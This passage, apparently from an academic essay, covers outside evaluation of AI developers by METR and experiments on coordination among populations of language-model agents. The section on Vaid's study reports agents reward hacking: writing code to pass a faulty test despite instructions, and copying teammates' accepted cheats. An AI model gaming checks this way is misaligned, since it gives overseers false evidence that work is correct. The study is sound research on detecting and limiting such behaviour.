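Outside evaluators have seen much more. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. In October, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team the employee-like access that Amodei had promised. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require redactions in set categories, including details of model architecture. METR is free to say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

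The dates of METR's reports give a rough measure of the present lag.

| What METR examined | Period it covered | Publication | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal models at four companies | 16 February to 16 March | 19 May | 9 to 13 weeks |
| Risks from Anthropic's models | 15 July | 5 November | 16 weeks |
| Anthropic's rate of progress | 12 August to 29 October | 5 November | 1 to 12 weeks |

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. If a joint limit had used that threshold, rivals would have learned of a possible breach 16 weeks late. In the illustrative table of tolerable lags, 16 weeks is just short enough at a hazard of 0.7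 but twice the tolerable lag at 0.6. It is also about as long as American models' lead over Chinese ones.

Published reports leave out much of what evaluators see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Coe and Vaynman describe the same conflict for enemy states.

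Redaction can also change the impression rivals get. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it called more likely too high than too low, but it still thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A rival that read only the public version could easily have underestimated Anthropic's speed.

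Even with full access, an evaluator can't measure a company's speed of AI progress precisely. METR estimated that Anthropic's speed had about doubled, but would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With that much uncertainty, an evaluator could hardly tell whether a company had kept a promise to slow down by a quarter.

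This kind of observation costs very little. Bot Mutiny reports that the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. If a person-year costs $500,000, the study cost METR around $260,000. At that rate, six full-time evaluators at each of five companies would cost $15 million a year, less than half of one per cent of a single unit in the running example. For a company, the risk that its secrets leak matters more than the money.

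Coverage is a bigger problem than money. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in its pilot risk assessments, but not xAI or any Chinese developer. If Deck and Nikiforakis's result carries over to AI developers, monitoring some of them closely may do little for cooperation while the rest are unobserved.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten or eliminate the lag. Each week, an evaluator could tell the other developers only whether a company was within an agreed limit, without publishing the evidence. This would reveal few secrets and raise fewer competition law problems than exchanging plans. But rivals would have to trust a verdict without seeing the evidence behind it. They would also need a limit that evaluators can check reliably, and METR's wide range suggests that a cap on computing power or a waiting period would be easier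 to certify than a rate of progress.

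## How populations of AI agents change conventions

Researchers can test the theory of tipping points directly on populations of AI agents, though these agents are very unlike companies. The agents here are copies of a language model that play a game from a written description. Researchers can set up the same population many times, change one sentence of the description or one player, and count how often the outcome changes. They can't rerun the real AI race with one more inspector or one more company committed to pacing.

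### A convention without a leader

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game like the one Centola and colleagues used with people. In each encounter, two randomly paired agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of only its own last five encounters, and its instructions never mentioned a wider population.

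The populations still settled on a single letter, in about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Agents also reached agreement in populations of 200 and with lists of 26 letters.

Some letters became the convention much more often than others, even when the model had no initial preference. With only Q and M on offer, agents running Llama 3.1 chose M 51 per cent of the time in their first encounter, 49 per cent in their second and 56 per cent in their third. The bias came from how agents interpreted a mixed record. An agent that had said M when its partner said Q, then Q when its partner said M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, agents chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Testing single agents on their first choice would not have revealed this bias.

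### Easier to enter than to leave

Ashery and colleagues then started populations in full agreement and added agents that always used the other letter. The share of committed agents needed to change the convention ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the population was leaving. Centola's human groups had needed about 25 per cent. Populations running Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

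In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured the threshold in both directions for every pair in a set of eight words. They used four open-weight models that are small by current standards, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Ashery and colleagues had used three larger open-weight models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows three pairs from populations running a DeepSeek model.

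| Pair of words | Committed share needed one way | Committed share needed to go back |
|---|---|---|
| V and VI | 3% | Over 63% |
| I and V | 21% | 29% |
| II and VIII | None, the population switches by itself | No share is enough |

Neither word in a pair earns a higher reward, so the difference must come from how the agents respond to what they have seen. A simple rule can produce it. Flint and colleagues' agents remembered three encounters, so suppose an agent uses word A if at least one of its last three partners did, and word B only if all three did. In a large population that has agreed on B, a single committed user of A is enough to convert everyone, because each agent it meets uses A for the next three encounters and passes it on. To switch back, an agent has to meet three users of B in a row, and the earlier calculation gives a committed share of 67 per cent for that. Language models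 don't follow a rule this tidy, but its results are close to the measured 3 and 63 per cent.

Under this rule, A's basin of attraction includes every starting point except unanimous use of B. If agents instead followed the majority of their last three partners, the two basins would be equal and the threshold would be 11 per cent in both directions. Flint and colleagues explain their results similarly, saying that committed agents move the boundary between the two basins and that for some pairs a few agents move it a long way.

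Ashery and colleagues also report that agents stray from a weak convention more often than from a strong one. Bergin and Lipman objected to stochastic stability on the grounds that players might make errors at different rates in different equilibria, as these agents do.

Population size also affects the threshold. In small populations, a few lucky encounters could decide the outcome, so the threshold varied between runs. As populations grew, it rose or fell and then settled. A trial with a few dozen agents could therefore overestimate or underestimate the threshold for a deployment of thousands.

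Moving through an intermediate convention sometimes reduced the share of committed agents needed for a change, and occasionally made possible a change that no committed group could achieve directly. Ellison's theory of stable halfway points suggests the same possibility. However, fewer than one in ten routes with a single intermediate step needed less total commitment than the direct change. So a safe convention may be less secure than it appears when tested only against direct challenges, and a population stuck in a bad convention may be able to leave it through an intermediate one.

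In both studies, all the conventions had the same payoff. The choice between racing and pacing depends on payoffs as well as habits, so neither study measured how many committed cooperators it takes to move a population from one to the other.

### What stands out to a language model

Agents in the naming game learn from past encounters, but agents that meet only once have to rely on focal points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had already answered. When the task was to match an unknown partner, the main group of models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. People drew on shared culture, while the models relied more on cues such as which option was in the middle. Asking the models for the most culturally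 relevant answer raised their performance to the human level or above.

More reasoning didn't help. One model often wrote a long argument and then chose the first item in a shuffled list. Models from the same family matched one another's choices more often than models from different families.

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found that the order of options mattered in *GT-HARMBENCH*, a set of 1,535 scenarios based on simple games. When two agents only had to choose the same option, they succeeded about 85 per cent of the time. Shuffling the options lowered this by 10.5 percentage points on average, so some of the apparent agreement came from reading the same list in the same order. An operator can give its own agents the same order at no cost, but it can't do this between its agents and another company's.

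### Games with something at stake

Most GT-HarmBench scenarios describe serious decisions, such as whether to limit autonomous weapons. Two copies of a model each choose once, without talking. Across 15 models, all since superseded, the pairs chose what was best for both sides together an average of 61 per cent of the time. The table gives this score for five of the models in the two games that matter most for AI races.

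| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

Of these five, Gemini 3 Flash comes closest to playing each game purely for its own payoff. Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because they responded to the harm in the story as well as the payoffs. In versions of the prisoner's dilemma with only the numbers and no story, models defected about 91 per cent of the time.

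Cobben and colleagues tested five interventions on six models by adding text to each scenario. The most effective, a trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each side, raised the average score from 62 to about 93 per cent. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points, and messages, penalties and side payments fell in between. The mediator may have worked partly because developers train language models to follow instructions, and a recommendation resembles an instruction.

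Messages and contracts led to more crashes in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. The crash rate rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with messages and to 38 per cent with contracts, because a model that expected the other driver to swerve often drove straight on. Reassurance helps in a stag hunt, but in Chicken, as in the prisoner's dilemma, a player who expects the other to cooperate can gain by taking advantage.

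Communication had a much larger effect in a four-player stag hunt. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) let each agent send one word before choosing. Cooperation rose from 0 to 96.7 per cent in groups of four different models, and from 52 to 100 per cent in groups with two models from each of two families.

They also tested communication in a game where agents contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish one another. When they multiplied the fund by 1.6, communication raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent but lowered average payoffs from 184 to 128, because agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. When they multiplied it by 4, communication raised contributions from 55 to 100 per cent and average payoffs from 458 to 480. If four players share the fund equally, a contributor gets back 40 per cent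 of its contribution in the first version and all of it in the second, so contributing cost nothing in the version where communication raised payoffs.

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) ran stag hunts in which groups of five agents needed at least three cooperators to succeed. They secretly reversed some agents' choices, both in the public record and in the outcome. Groups succeeded 97 per cent of the time with one agent reversed and 12 per cent with four reversed. But with four reversed, the agents' original choices would still have succeeded 78 per cent of the time, so most of the drop came from the reversals themselves, not from false reports discouraging agents from cooperating.

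In that game, an agent that cooperated received 4 if cooperation succeeded and nothing if it failed, while an agent that made the safe choice received 2. An agent should therefore cooperate if it thinks each of the others is at least 39 per cent likely to do so, a much lower threshold than the 71 per cent in the running example. The agents' choices largely matched a threshold rule of this kind, applied to the reports they had seen, but this doesn't show that they calculated a threshold.

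### Language models in an AI race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the race that Fernández Domingos and Han had run with human pairs. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent and people at 56 per cent. The human players were also more varied, and their play covered all eleven patterns the researchers identified, while every Claude Opus 5 run fell into one of two.

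The researchers also checked whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race in only 37 per cent of tests and the expected payoff in 17 per cent.

The model's choices also changed with the wording. Depending on the story used to present the same game, the share of unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third. When the letters P and Q replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe", the story affected the model's choices only if P stood for safe. The researchers don't treat these as informed choices, because the model failed the related comprehension test.

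The predicted switch from unsafe to safe play at high risk didn't appear either. With one of the stories, Qwen never chose the unsafe option at any level of risk. A player that can't work out its expected payoff won't respond reliably to a small change in it, so even correctly calculated fines and subsidies could fail on such agents.

Frontier models in late 2026 can do this arithmetic, but capable models also follow cues in their instructions. The researchers described the executive of each agent's company as having one of six attitudes to risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in seven models, including Claude Opus 5.

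### How cheating spreads through a team

Companies already use teams of agents to write software. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines how one agent's misconduct affects the rest of a team. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a correct solution could not pass. He told them not to write code to suit the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. The 17 preregistered experiments covered 20,111 agents and six commercial models, and most of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Luna.

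When working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent when the record held only honest work. A single accepted cheat was usually enough to have this effect. In GPT-4.1, for example, it raised cheating from 9 to 86 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

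Rejecting a cheat only partly prevented other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Agents may copy a rejected cheat because they can still learn from it how to pass the test.

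The habit of cheating carried over to new problems within the same conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. Most of this difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

In Sumer Vaid's experiment, a cheat passed the test whether or not other agents cheated, so the agents were not playing a coordination game. Seeing a teammate cheat changed what an agent thought was allowed, and perhaps what it knew how to do. Vaid tested the first explanation by changing only the label on a cheat, and agents copied it much more often when it was labeled "accepted". The agents were more like people who litter where they see litter than developers who race because they expect their rivals to race.

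### Instructions, seeded agents and who sees whom

The easiest measure for an agent population is to change its default instructions, which an operator can do for every agent at once. Vaid traced much of the early cheating to a statement in the instructions that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. With that statement, 30 of 68 single agents cheated before seeing anyone else's work, compared with 4 of 68 without it. The statement was true and looked harmless, so operators would have to test ordinary instructions for effects like this.

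Advice drawn from experience can also lower agents' earnings. Madmoun and Lahlou had agents play several short games in which defecting usually earns more, then gave them strategic lessons that another AI model had written about those games. In a longer game afterwards, these agents earned 27 per cent less than agents with no training. Agents that played the same short games but received bland lessons earned 19 per cent more than the untrained agents. An operator that gives its agents summaries of past failures may therefore teach them to expect more failures.

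Seeding a population with well-behaved agents is less effective than the naming game suggests. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated and 64, a quarter of the network, always worked honestly. Cheating among the rest still reached 30 per cent within four rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but only 12 per cent when they also posted warnings about the faulty test.

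Timing mattered even more in small teams. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record held no ruling on the cheat, and 82 per cent did if the record already marked it as accepted. With no ruling in the record, two warnings almost eliminated cheating. Sumer Vaid therefore recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that honest agents' warnings arrive before then.

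An operator can also decide which agents see one another's actions. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) varied this in six games, each played by ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B. Seeing more of one another's past choices helped or made no difference when each agent's interest matched the group's, but it hurt when agents could gain at the group's expense. In a game of voluntary contributions, the group did best when agents couldn't see one another's choices, because agents who could see them mostly copied low contributions.

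The arrangement of links mattered mainly in the games where visibility did harm. The worst arrangement was two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge, which gave the group a total payoff 13 to 33 per cent lower than the best one did. In Vaid's networks, cheating spread slightly less when links were clustered (26 per cent, against 34 per cent when they were not), but the experiment was too small to confirm the difference. Operators therefore can't draw a common rule about clustering from the two studies.

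In Ilami and Heydari's stag hunt, the good outcome required all ten agents to cooperate, and cooperating made sense for an agent only if it was about 94 per cent sure that each of the others would too. Large human groups usually fail to cooperate in such conditions. Ilami and Heydari's agents cooperated under almost any arrangement of links, while Madmoun and Lahlou's mixed groups of four never did without talking. Results from one model don't show how another model would behave, let alone a company.

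### Why companies may behave differently

In most of these experiments, every agent is a copy of the same model, so they all share any slight bias, and its effects add up. A handful of companies with different owners, leaders and fears would not share a bias like this. The agents in the naming games also met partners at random, as Centola's players did, and forgot everything beyond their last few encounters, whereas companies remember broken promises for years.

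The agents had little at stake. Qwen's choices depended on which letter stood for "safe", but a company loses the same amount by slowing down whatever the choice is called. Results that depend on a sentence in the instructions therefore probably don't apply to companies, and outsiders can't rewrite the instructions of OpenAI or DeepSeek. Pham and colleagues also point out that their race leaves out collective harm, regulation, communication between players, and uncertainty about what each player can do.

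The finding about reassurance is more likely to carry over to rival companies, because it depends on the structure of the game and people show the same pattern. Experiments with copies of one model may still make coordination look easier than it is. In GT-HarmBench, scores were about 6 points lower on average when different models played each other. Rival companies are more like different models than like copies, and they also have conflicting interests.
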